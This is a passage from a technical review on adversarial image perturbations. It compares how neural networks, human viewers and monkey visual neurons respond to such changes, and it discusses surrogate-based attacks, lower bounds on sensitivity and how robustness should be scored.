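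This test is also somewhat unfair, because the experimenters chose labels they expected to tempt people. The test with 48 labels avoids hand-picked alternatives. In that test, people matched the machine about five times as often as chance but disagreed with it nine times out of ten. So people notice some of the features the networks use, but those features rarely lead them to the networks' answer.

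Dujmović and colleagues generated static-like images that networks labelled confidently, but people's choices among them were no better than chance. They also tested images that fooled many networks at once. When choosing among competing labels, two randomly chosen networks agreed on such an image more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. However, nobody had designed these images using a simulated retina or any other feature of human vision.

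The dispute has little bearing on tiny changes to photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda picture, even in a forced choice. They thought this reflected the limits of the eye and the screen, not how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight cannot be the main explanation for the gap between people and networks, because many attacks make changes that anyone can see, such as altering an object's colour or pose, and people ignore them.

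### How the question changes the answer

The clearest evidence that the wording of a test matters comes from sound. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors turned spoken commands into noises that a speech-recognition program could transcribe but listeners could not. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, made new noises in the same way, using a white-box attack on the speech program CMU Sphinx. People transcribed these noises correctly 0.6% of the time when they heard each one once, and never when they could replay it as often as they liked. They transcribed ordinary computer-generated speech correctly at least 97% of the time.

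The researchers then asked easier questions, each with two possible answers. People could tell a noise from the same noise played backwards 70.6% of the time, and 63.8% in a repeat of the experiment. They also correctly completed familiar phrases, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", 67.6% of the time. These were the 20 phrases, out of 54, that earlier listeners had found easiest to recognise as speech, and hearing one word might have been enough to guess the ending.

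The most demanding test used sums such as "six minus two", where mishearing any word usually gives the wrong answer. Given two possible answers, people chose the right one 64.6% of the time. Someone who heard only "minus" might guess the smaller number, so the researchers checked the trials in which that guess would be wrong. People were still right 67.8% of the time on those trials.

Lepori and Firestone conclude that people could understand most or all of the words. If listeners either knew the answer or guessed, as in the omelette calculation, their score of 64.6% implies they knew about three sums in ten. That is far more than the transcription test suggested, but far less than the speech program achieved. Knowing to expect single digits and "plus" or "minus" also helped them.

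Lepori and Firestone call these "sensitive tests" and suggest time limits as another way to make a test sensitive. Asking people to name an altered photograph would have missed the shifts that Veerabadran and colleagues found. But a forced choice doesn't let people report that they see neither a cat nor a dog, so a reliable shift does not mean that anyone saw either animal.

A single top label may hide partial recognition in machines too, though Lepori and Firestone leave that question open. A tester could check whether a network that labels an altered panda "gibbon" still scores "panda" above "sofa". If it did, the network would have kept some of the right information, much as listeners who could not write down a sum could sometimes choose its answer.

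## Can a good model of the visual system stand in for access to a brain?

Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues shifted people's answers by a few percentage points with patterns designed using ordinary image classifiers. Those networks had learned to label photographs, which doesn't guarantee that they respond to small changes as a brain does. Neuroscientists also use networks to predict how particular neurons in a monkey's brain will respond to a picture. If such a network predicts well enough, an attacker can follow its gradient in place of the brain's, which nobody can compute.

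### Why a borrowed gradient gives a lower bound

Let r(x) be a target's response to an image x, such as how fast a neuron fires or what share of viewers answer "dog". The most that a change of total length ε can do to this response is

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| over all δ no longer than ε

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) define the sensitivity of a monkey's neurons this way in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. An attacker who has the target's gradients can search for the maximum directly. Anyone else has to find the best change for a surrogate, written δ′, and show the target x + δ′. Since δ′ is one of the changes that the maximum covers,

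|r(x) − r(x + δ′)| ≤ s(x, ε)

The borrowed change can't do more than the best one, so a transfer attack gives a lower bound on the target's sensitivity.

How far the bound falls short depends on the surrogate. Suppose the target and the surrogate are both adding classifiers, and θ is the angle between their lists of weights. A change of fixed length that follows the surrogate's weights moves the target cos θ times as far as the best change of that length would. For a random pattern, as before, this fraction is typically about 1/388. If cos θ is 0.1, the surrogate's change moves the target about 39 times as far as random static does, but only a tenth as far as the best change would. If the target hardly responds, the experimenter can't tell whether the target is robust or the surrogate is poor.

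### Attacking people through adversarially trained networks

In an experiment on people, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*) found that changing the surrogate made a large difference. They took photographs from nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and altered them by following the gradient of a ResNet-50. Some changes led away from the correct category, and others led towards one of the other eight. They used four versions of the network, one ordinary and three adversarially trained against changes of total length 1, 3 or 10.

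Pixel values run from 0 to 1 on this scale, and two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. The researchers concentrated on changes of up to 30 because they had found that people can still recognize images after random changes of that size. A change of 30, spread evenly, moves every value by about 20 steps out of 255, five times the limit in RobustBench's ImageNet tests. Viewers can see such a change, though it is small compared with the distance between photographs.

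The team recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200, with no mask. Nine buttons then appeared in random positions, and people had unlimited time to choose one. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected the results for it.

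Pictures made with the network trained at length 3 altered about 90% of people's answers when the change had length 30. Pictures made with the ordinary network, from the same photographs and within the same limit, had almost no effect. When an attack aimed for a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of that category, within the same limit, had no measurable effect. However, a change of length 30 is large enough to add visible parts of another animal, so some people may have correctly reported what the altered picture showed.

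The targeted attack, which pushes people towards a chosen category, also worked on photographs from outside the training collection. It succeeded 51% of the time on other pictures of the same nine kinds of animal and 55% of the time on pictures from the internet and social media. It succeeded 70% of the time when it started from pure noise, although the results often looked unconvincing. Adversarial training with larger image changes didn't always make the attack stronger. For a given size of change, the network trained with changes of length 10 disrupted people's answers less than the one trained with changes of length 3.

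Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds also made little difference. This weakens one explanation of the earlier experiments with briefly shown pictures, that people are vulnerable only when they have little time to look. It doesn't show how people would answer after studying a picture for a minute.

### Why the comparison uses a gray-box network

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also wanted to know whether people and networks were equally easy to fool. They couldn't use the network that designed the pictures for this comparison, because the attack had used its exact gradients and nobody had access to the viewers' gradients. So they ran a gray-box test on another network with the same level of adversarial training. This second network was in something like the viewers' position, since both received pictures designed on another system.

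For ordinary networks the gap was huge, with the gray-box network misidentifying pictures that people identified easily. For networks trained at length 3, most of the gap disappeared, but the pictures still had to be changed about twice as much to alter the same share of people's answers as of the gray-box network's.

This result doesn't show that people are twice as robust, because the gray-box network resembles the surrogate far more closely than a brain does, as in the 2018 experiment. In the adding example, suppose the surrogate's fraction is 0.8 for the gray-box network and 0.4 for a person. Even if both were equally sensitive to their own worst changes, the person would need twice the change. Nobody knows the real fractions, so the factor of two could reflect human robustness, a poor match between surrogate and brain, or some of each.

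### Six days with one monkey's neurons

An attacker can improve a surrogate by fitting it to the target's responses. Guo and colleagues did this with a monkey, recording from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. Their search was limited to images close to a given photograph, whereas earlier searches evolved new pictures to excite a neuron.

1. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and added a layer that turned its internal values into a predicted response for each site. At the start, the weights in this layer were random.
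2. For each site, they ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the model, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it, and kept the change with the larger predicted effect.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and counted the spikes at every site from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
4. At the end of the day, they retrained the whole model on the recordings and used it to design pictures for the next day.

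They repeated this over six days, in sessions of about five hours. They shuffled the pictures so that an original and its altered version appeared 25 minutes apart on average. Neurons respond differently to a picture that has just been shown, but the delay made this an unlikely explanation for the results.

The researchers had 20,000 samples for fitting the model on the second day and 100,000 on the sixth. Over that period, the effect of a change of length 1 on the neurons grew 2.7-fold. The monkey and the size limit stayed the same, and only the attacker improved. If the team had stopped on the second day, the neurons would have seemed 2.7 times as robust as they did on the sixth.

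Spike counts vary even when the same picture appears twice, so averaging the absolute differences between counts would make an unaffected neuron look sensitive. Guo and colleagues avoided this by using the previous day's model to predict whether each altered picture would raise or lower the response. They counted a difference in the predicted direction as positive and one in the other direction as negative. Noise then cancels out on average, and every wrong prediction lowers the estimate, so their figure is a conservative estimate of the neurons' sensitivity even to the pictures they used.

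### Neurons compared with network units

A neuron's response is a number of spikes and a network unit's is a number without a natural scale. To compare them, the researchers divided each sensitivity by σ, the standard deviation of that neuron's or unit's responses to many ordinary photographs:

normalised sensitivity = s(ε) / σ

Units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 moved by more than ten times their σ. The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as these units, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks.

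The attacker had far more access to the units than to the neurons. For each unit and photograph, the researchers ran a white-box search from 100 random starting points, took 250 steps from each, and kept the best result. This gave them 25,000 steps along the unit's exact gradient, compared with 100 steps on an imperfect model of the monkey for the neurons. They also searched separately for increases and decreases, and let each search begin with twice the permitted change before shrinking it.

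This imbalance makes the neurons look more robust than they are. Even so, they came out slightly more sensitive than the adversarially trained units, and a better attack on the neurons could only widen that difference. The tenfold gap between the neurons and the ordinary network is less certain, because a better attack on the neurons would shrink it. The sites all came from one animal, but every site responded to the changes, and one typical site responded to changes made to most of the photographs tested.

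Some of the changes were tiny. In a separate test, people who compared a photograph with a version altered by a length of 1 were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Turning a single black pixel white is a larger change, with a length of 1.73.

The researchers also identified which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories drew the strongest and weakest responses from each site. A change of length about 2.5 to 4 made a site respond to a picture from its weakest category as strongly as to pictures from its strongest. At a length of 10, the altered pictures produced an average of 310 spikes a second across 17 sites, compared with 216 for the strongest categories. Yet the altered pictures didn't usually look like members of the strongest category.

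### Choosing which neurons to move

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder task in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*: changing activity at chosen sites in inferior temporal cortex without affecting neighbouring ones. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded a monkey's responses to more than 10,000 photographs, each shown twice. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the responses at about ten reliable sites and used it to alter a new set of photographs. The next day they showed the monkey the originals and the altered versions, typically 40 times each. They report six such experiments in three monkeys.

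In one experiment, the researchers targeted three of seven sites in turn. The targeted site's response rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations on average, while the other sites' responses mostly stayed close to their normal level. The researchers then tried to raise the activity of combinations of sites. They typically achieved a shift of 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about 2.6 times as large as the unintended shift on any single picture.

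The attack also worked when the team imitated natural viewing by showing sequences of eight crops from one scene, each for about as long as a glance. But every crop needed its own pattern, and the model predicted that no single pattern would work on all photographs. An attacker would therefore need to know in advance what the monkey was about to see.

The model correctly ranked which combinations of sites would be easiest to move, but overestimated how far they would go. The researchers suggest that each monkey may have peculiarities that no single network captures, that the network may be a wrong model of the visual system, or that they may have fitted it to the sites imprecisely. To test the last possibility, they treated some of the network's own units as a simulated monkey and fitted the model to those units' responses, using as many pictures as ImageNet contains. The ratio of intended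 to unintended effects was still five times worse than predicted.

In this simulation the network was a perfect model of the "brain" by construction, and imprecise fitting alone caused the loss of precision. That loss doesn't directly measure how far a lower bound on sensitivity falls below the true value, but it gives some reason to expect that attacks through fitted models miss a good deal of the sensitivity.

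### Good predictors can be poor guides

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it makes sense to choose the network that best predicts the brain's responses to ordinary photographs. They fitted a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, using 800 photographs. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

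The researchers then used each model to turn ten photographs into graded series of 11 pictures, meant to raise or lower a neuron's firing step by step. They showed the series to the monkey the next day. The correlation between the intended steps and the recorded firing, averaged over five sites, was 0.855 for the adversarially trained model and 0.470 for the ordinary model. In another monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The team also made pictures for which the two models gave opposite predictions, and only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

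Prince and co-authors published a larger follow-up study in 2026. Reznik and colleagues cite it as evidence that adversarially trained networks control neurons more strongly than ordinary ones do. The abstract of a related conference talk, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), reports that an adversarially trained vision transformer also steered neurons as intended. Pictures from the adversarially trained models looked more "shape-like", while those from the other models looked more "texture-like".

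Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. A model learns from photographs, which vary a lot in some respects and very little in others, such as very fine detail. If the model gives too much weight to something that hardly varies, its predictions barely get worse. But an attack changes the picture in proportion to the model's weights, so much of the change it is allowed to make goes into the overweighted feature.

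Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature A, with a weight of 1, and that A varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 10. Another feature, B, varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and has no effect on the neuron. A fitted model gives A the correct weight of 1 and wrongly gives B a weight of 3:

neuron = A
model = A + 3B

On photographs, the model's error has a standard deviation of only 0.3, and its correlation with the neuron is above 0.999. If an attacker makes a change of total length L in the direction of the model's weights, most of it goes into B, and A changes by only L/√10, or 0.32L. The neuron's response therefore changes by 0.32L, which is less than a third of the L that the best change would produce and a tenth of the 3.16L that the model predicted.

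The same example shows why a model that is poor for making pictures can still be good at ranking them. If the pictures came from a better model and differed mainly in A, the faulty model would rank them correctly. The Harvard group found the same pattern in real models. Some couldn't be used to make pictures that drove neurons, but could predict which pictures made with other models would.

Scores for resemblance to the brain are therefore an unreliable way to choose a surrogate, and they don't reliably pick out robust networks either. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 networks on 106 tests, most of them measures of similarity to primate brains or human behaviour, and attacked each network with AutoAttack. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour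 at most 7.1%.

Similar results have appeared in models of human brain regions, but so far only in computer tests. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that small image changes designed on ordinary models looked like noise. Changes designed on adversarially trained models had to be larger, but they reliably affected other models, especially other robust ones, and their size alone didn't explain this. The altered images could be tested on people.

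A network can be a useful guide to the visual system without being a good copy of it, since even a surrogate with a fraction of 0.1 moves its target much further than chance would. Adversarially trained networks are the best surrogates for people so far, but even they are not good copies. Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed one robust classifier's probabilities, with realistic disagreement between people. On pictures designed to make that classifier and another disagree, it would have matched the simulated viewers 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. With real viewers the figure was only about half.

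### From one neuron to a decision

A person uses a great many neurons to identify a dog, so changing the response of one need not change the answer. Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. They suggest that recognition may not be robust, or that some unknown mechanism corrects the errors, either across the whole population of neurons or in a later brain area.

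A third possibility is that small changes to many neurons add up. Suppose a decision depends on the sum of 1,000 neurons that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of σ. Across photographs, the sum has a standard deviation of √1,000 σ, or about 32σ. An attack that moves one neuron by 3σ shifts the sum by less than a tenth of its standard deviation, which would seldom change the decision. An attack that moves every neuron by only 0.1σ in the same direction shifts the sum by 100σ, or about three standard deviations.

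Attacks on single neurons therefore don't test the vulnerability that matters most for decisions, and could make it look larger or smaller than it is. The 2025 monkey experiments come closer because they changed activity at combinations of sites, but about ten sites is a tiny sample of the area's roughly ten million neurons. The altered pictures also looked nearly the same as the originals to the researchers, who take this as a hint that many different states of these neurons go with much the same perception. They didn't test what the monkeys saw.

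Other evidence does show that changing activity in this part of the brain can change decisions. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to choose where to electrically stimulate the high-level visual cortex of two macaques doing a recognition task, and the stimulation changed their choices. But an electric current acts on neurons directly, and there may be no small change to a picture that would produce the same pattern of activity.

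In an earlier paper, *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020), Yuan, Xiao, Livingstone and their co-authors tried to use a model of neurons to change decisions through images alone. They fitted the model to face-selective neurons in macaques, then altered images until the predicted responses matched those for a different category. Guo and colleagues note that the model was built on an ordinary network and that the changes, with lengths of 21.4 to 43, were visible to anyone.

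The table puts the sizes from these experiments on one scale.

| Total length | Steps per value, if spread evenly | What happens at this size, or where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Monkey neurons respond, and people can't detect the change |
| 3 | 2 | Training limit of the best surrogate for people |
| 6.1 | 4 | Largest change allowed in RobustBench's ImageNet tests |
| 10 | 7 | Neurons respond more strongly than to their favourite photographs |
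| 30 | 20 | About 90% of people's answers change |
| 130 | 85 | Typical distance between two photographs |

The perturbations that strongly affected neurons were much smaller than those that produced the 90% effect on people, but the two attacks had different access. Guo and colleagues refitted their surrogate to the neurons under attack for six days, while Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did not fit theirs to their viewers.

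Refitting improved the attack on neurons 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, more than the factor of two separating people from the gray-box network. If refitting to people's answers helped as much, and if the effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change, people's apparent advantage over the adversarially trained network would disappear. Nobody has tried this refitting. The present results fit limited attacker access and an error-correcting mechanism in the brain equally well.

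In an online forum discussion of the monkey study, one reader was willing to bet that the monkey would identify the pictures correctly if it had more than 100 milliseconds. The monkey didn't have to identify anything in the study, so the results don't show whether the reader was right.

### What a lower bound supports

A lower bound on people's vulnerability can refute a claim that they are robust. Researchers found pictures that altered 90% of people's answers, and however they found them, the pictures show that some changes of length 30 alter what people report. A better model of the brain could raise the 90% but wouldn't remove the effect.

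The bound can't show that people are robust. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave a correct bound close to zero for changes of up to 30, but someone with no other surrogate might have concluded that people were safe throughout that range. The same caution now applies to smaller changes. When Veerabadran and colleagues limited the change in each value to 2 steps, their most careful test found a shift of two percentage points. Attacks made with a better surrogate might produce the same shift at this size, or a shift of forty points.

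Attacks on people and on machines both give only lower bounds on vulnerability, although white-box attacks on a network give much tighter ones. A comparison is fairly safe when the target that faced the weaker attack is still more vulnerable. The monkey's neurons meet this condition when compared with adversarially trained units, but people don't when compared with the gray-box network.

The bound for people also describes an average viewer. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo pooled answers from many people, with as few as two viewers for some pictures, and showed everyone changes designed on the same networks. They say they don't know which of the nearby changes work on everybody and which work on only one person. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual visual systems may have their own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because targeting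 one observer is so hard.

Guo and colleagues propose testing this with an iterative experiment on behaviour, like the one they ran on neurons. The experimenter would fit a network to one person's answers, attack that network, show the person the resulting pictures and fit it again. This would yield data much more slowly than the neural experiment, in which the monkey saw five pictures a second and each picture gave a reading from all 21 sites. A person who answers every three seconds would need about 83 hours to provide 100,000 answers, each a single keypress.

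## When has a person been fooled, and when has the image changed?

If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until most viewers call it a crab, the viewers may be mistaken, or the photograph may have become a picture of a crab. Researchers judge a machine's mistakes by what people see, so everyone agrees that the network is wrong about the panda, which people still see as a panda. This standard leaves room for doubt when an attack works on people, as when Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered about 90% of their viewers' answers.

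Some questions have answers that don't depend on what people think. Since 91 is 7 × 13, a person who calls it prime is wrong even if everyone else agrees. Elsayed and colleagues use prime numbers to make this point and note that the right answer is harder to define for pictures. An ordinary photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera, but an altered one probably no longer matches any real scene.

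### Whose label counts

Elsayed and colleagues scored every answer against the label people gave the original photograph. They limited most changes to 32 steps because they judged that viewers with unlimited time would still name the same animal. So a viewer who saw a spider for a sixteenth of a second and pressed "snake" was wrong by the standard of people who could look for longer.

This standard fails when people with unlimited time change their answers too, because then nobody is left to judge which answers are right. Elsayed and colleagues write that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels. They came close to this problem in a supplement, where they altered a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. A change of only 8 steps made it look more like a dog. They didn't use this picture in the experiment.

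Another option is to use the label that people give the altered picture. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, do this for attacks that have no limit on pixel changes, such as recolouring a wall. For them, an altered version x′ of a correctly classified picture x is an adversarial example only if it meets three conditions:

1. The label that people most often choose is the same for x and x′.
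2. The network gives x′ a different label.
3. People rate x′ as hardly more modified than x, so that |average rating of x′ − average rating of x| ≤ Δ, where Δ is a small tolerance.

The first condition excludes any picture that most viewers now see as something else. If a picture of a horse now looks like a dog to most people, it is not an adversarial example, whatever label the network gives it. The drawback is that people as a group can never be wrong, although one viewer can still disagree with the rest.

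The third condition is about noticing a change, not misnaming the object. Fazlija and colleagues tested six published attacks on 346 people, and none of the attacks met it.

The two ways of scoring agree about the panda but can disagree about other pictures. Suppose the original shows a horse:

| Answers to the altered picture | Scored by people's label for the original | Scored by people's label for the altered picture |
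|---|---|---|
| Network says "dog", people say "horse" | Network wrong | Network wrong |
| Network and people say "dog" | Both wrong | Both right |
| Network says "horse", people say "dog" | People wrong | Network wrong |
| Network says "horse", people see only coloured noise | Network right | No label to score against |

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced pictures like the one in the last row by reversing the usual attack. He set a minimum total length for the change and adjusted it so that the network kept its correct answer. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the network kept the right label with almost complete confidence while the objects turned into coloured noise. In a pilot study, five people did much worse than the network. The network is perfect on these pictures when scored by the original label, but few people would call this good vision.

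### A ceiling on measured robustness

Testers score robust accuracy against each image's original label. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues call a limit of 8 steps the most common. Scoring by the original label then assumes that no change within that limit can turn a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this assumption. They trained a network that labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the research team then classified the attacked versions of the other 2,629 pictures in batches of 100 over several days. They chose among the ten categories and marked their confidence as low or high. They also classified the unaltered versions. The researchers also had GPT-4 classify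 the attacked pictures.

The three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly on average, or 64%. If they would also have been right about all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

By the same method, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

The assumption about the 7,371 pictures favours people, who would probably have misread a few of them. But the attack didn't cause all of their mistakes. The three judges' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they misread roughly a third as many originals as attacked pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. So the attack probably accounts for about six of the nine and a half points by which people fall short of 100%. Three colleagues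 who know the purpose of the study are also a very small sample, as Bartoldson et al. acknowledge.

The researchers called 727 of the attacked pictures invalid, meaning that these no longer clearly showed their original category. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers describe many of these as clear pictures of the wrong animal. The rest showed no clear object.

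Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The correction is one-sided because the judges looked only at pictures that the network had misclassified. The attack may have changed some pictures of horses so that people saw dogs while the network still classified them as horses, and those pictures still count as correct answers for the network.

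The researchers also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, and extrapolated the results. They predict that with unlimited computing and ideal data, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They see the match with the human figure as support for both figures. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the extrapolation goes far beyond any network they trained. The best network on RobustBench is about 15 points below the predicted ceiling, and the researchers estimate that reaching human performance by scaling up current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 powerful graphics processors.

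As Bartoldson and colleagues note, the 90% figure also doesn't measure how their judges would perform if someone attacked them directly. Suppose a network answered exactly as one particular person does. An attacker with its gradients could search for any change within 8 steps that altered the answer, and the benchmark would count each one as a failure. The network's robust accuracy would then equal the person's accuracy against a white-box attack, which nobody knows. It could be well below 90%, so a network that saw exactly as people do might get a mediocre score.

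Attacks that change what an image appears to show can affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that could be either a dog or a horse after the kind of attack used in adversarial training. A network trained on the attacked picture still learns to answer "horse".

There doesn't seem to have been a larger count since. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture where the audience saw pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, that an attack had altered by at most 8 steps. From a short list of labels, they picked the one the attacker had targeted. This suggests that the effect isn't unique to CIFAR-10, but the evidence is informal and gives no rate.

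Other attacks leave people's answers almost unchanged. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that lays geometric masks over photographs from ten distinct categories. Six people with no time limit classified the images correctly more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, while several networks did much worse. The original labels were therefore a fair standard for the masked photographs, but researchers have to check this separately for each kind of attack.

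### Why equal sizes can look different

A tester could try to avoid the problem by setting the limit so low that no change within it could alter what people see. This requires a measure of size that follows human perception, and neither common measure does.

The relationship between the two measures depends on picture size. A change of 8 steps to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture has a total length of 1.74. The same change to every value of a 224 by 224 pixel picture has a total length of 12.2. If the tester kept the total length at 1.74, an equal change to every value in the larger picture could be only about one step.

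How visible a change is also depends on how large each pixel appears on the screen. Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures 15 centimetres wide from 61 centimetres away. At that width, a CIFAR-10 pixel would be nearly half a centimetre across, while a pixel in their higher-resolution pictures would be less than a millimetre across. Changes to a CIFAR-10 picture therefore appear as coarse blocks, and an animal's ear may be only two or three pixels wide. This may be part of the reason why 8 steps can turn a horse into a dog in CIFAR-10 pictures, and the 90% ceiling may not apply to pictures with more pixels.

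The sharp central part of a person's view is only about 5 degrees across. From 61 centimetres, that is a circle about 5.3 centimetres wide, or a tenth of the picture's area. A point at a distance c from where the viewer is looking, on a screen at distance d, lies at an angle of

θ = arctan(c / d)

The smallest detail the eye can resolve grows roughly in proportion to θ, which is about 7 degrees at the middle of the picture's edge.

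Suppose an attacker raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 4 steps in a fine checkerboard. Near the edge of the picture, the eye may blur the pattern to an average of zero, so the viewer sees no change. The same increases and decreases arranged in broad patches survive the blur, although both patterns have the same largest change and the same total length. If the viewer moves back to 122 centimetres, every angle roughly halves, and the checkerboard becomes harder to see even at the centre. A network without a simulated retina receives every pixel equally sharply. Elsayed and colleagues also note that a small change can look larger in a dark part of a picture.

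A change can also be large when measured but hardly visible to people. If an attacker takes a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and shifts it sideways by one pixel, every value changes by the full 255 steps, but a viewer still sees the same stripes. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about slight shifts and rotations of ordinary photographs, and adds that a small measured change can sometimes greatly alter what people see.

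Studies have found that people notice changes at very different rates under the same limit. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds were altered. They noticed most changes of 4 steps and more than 80% of changes of 8 steps. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people identified 27.4% of pictures with changes of up to 8 steps and 42% of those with changes of up to 16. The attacks and photographs differed, and people's willingness to say "altered" probably did too. Someone guessing at random would have flagged half of the pictures.

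A second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compared four attacks, all with a limit of 16 steps. Ten people each saw 40 pictures and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 pictures were altered, so the average had to be 50%, and the 30% means only that those pictures looked less altered than the others. It doesn't show that people failed to notice the changes. But the range from 30% to 84% shows that the limit is a poor guide to how altered a picture looks to people.

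Changes of equal total length can differ just as much in how well they hide an object. Borji used a separately trained network as a stand-in for human viewers. It recognised 49% of his CIFAR-10 pictures after a change of total length 16, but only about 15% after random static of the same length. His five-person pilot was too small to test this difference on people.

Attempts to find better measures have had mixed results. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested the whole family of measures that includes both common ones, along with several alternatives, one of them based on a network's internal values. None matched people's judgements. The paper also found that half of 27 papers used the common measures simply because other papers did. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, a distance also computed from a network's internal values, correlated well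 with how visible changes were to people across seven kinds of attack at three sizes each. But if researchers use a network to decide which changes are small, their comparison between networks and people depends partly on how networks measure similarity.

### Disagreement without an answer key

Reznik and colleagues avoided both problems, because the pictures on which their robust networks disagreed came from an image generator. There was no original label to preserve and no change to measure. Their four networks form six pairs, and the researchers looked for pictures that split each pair. If one network was to answer A, such as "lion", and the other B, such as "race car", the search minimised

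−ln p₁(A | x) − ln p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for the picture x. The sum is close to zero only if each network is almost certain of its own answer. There were eight categories, which can be assigned to two networks in 56 ways. The researchers kept three pictures for each combination, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008.

Ten people judged each picture. They had unlimited time to choose between the two labels, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the labels came from networks.

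Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. People therefore gave largely consistent answers, which the networks failed to predict.

The four networks' scores had to average 50%, but they could have differed widely. If one network had responded to the pictures as people do, it would have scored about 86%. The others would have scored about 14% against it and 50% against each other, or 38% on average. Instead, all four scores were within three points of each other, so none of the networks came close to responding as people do.

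Unclear pictures don't explain why the networks disagreed with people so often. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other viewers' majority answers were right about 93% of the time.

An error rate would not have revealed this. It requires an answer key, and it doesn't show whether two systems make the same mistakes. If a person and a network each misread 10 pictures out of 100, they might give the same answer on all 100 or on as few as 80.

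Robust accuracy also covers only pictures close to the test photographs. Adversarial training had taught the four networks to keep the same answer within 4 steps of a photograph, but it had not directly taught them where one category should end and another begin further away. People answer consistently for many pictures in that region. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of their seventeen additional networks matched people better.

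Disagreement over a picture's label doesn't show which answer is wrong. A generated picture that one network labels a lion and another a race car may have no correct label, and viewers could not choose "neither". This matters less when the question is whether networks classify pictures as people do, because people's answers are then the standard.

The method doesn't remove the difference in access either, because the search targeted only the networks. The same four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures designed to make other pairs of networks disagree, so being targeted lowered a network's agreement with people by between 13 and 23 points.

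The comparison with the seventeen untargeted networks is fairer. People agreed with each other 14 points more often than with these networks. But many of the seventeen have similar designs to the four targets, so pictures chosen to make those four disagree are likely to cause more trouble for the seventeen than for people. This may explain some of the 14-point gap.

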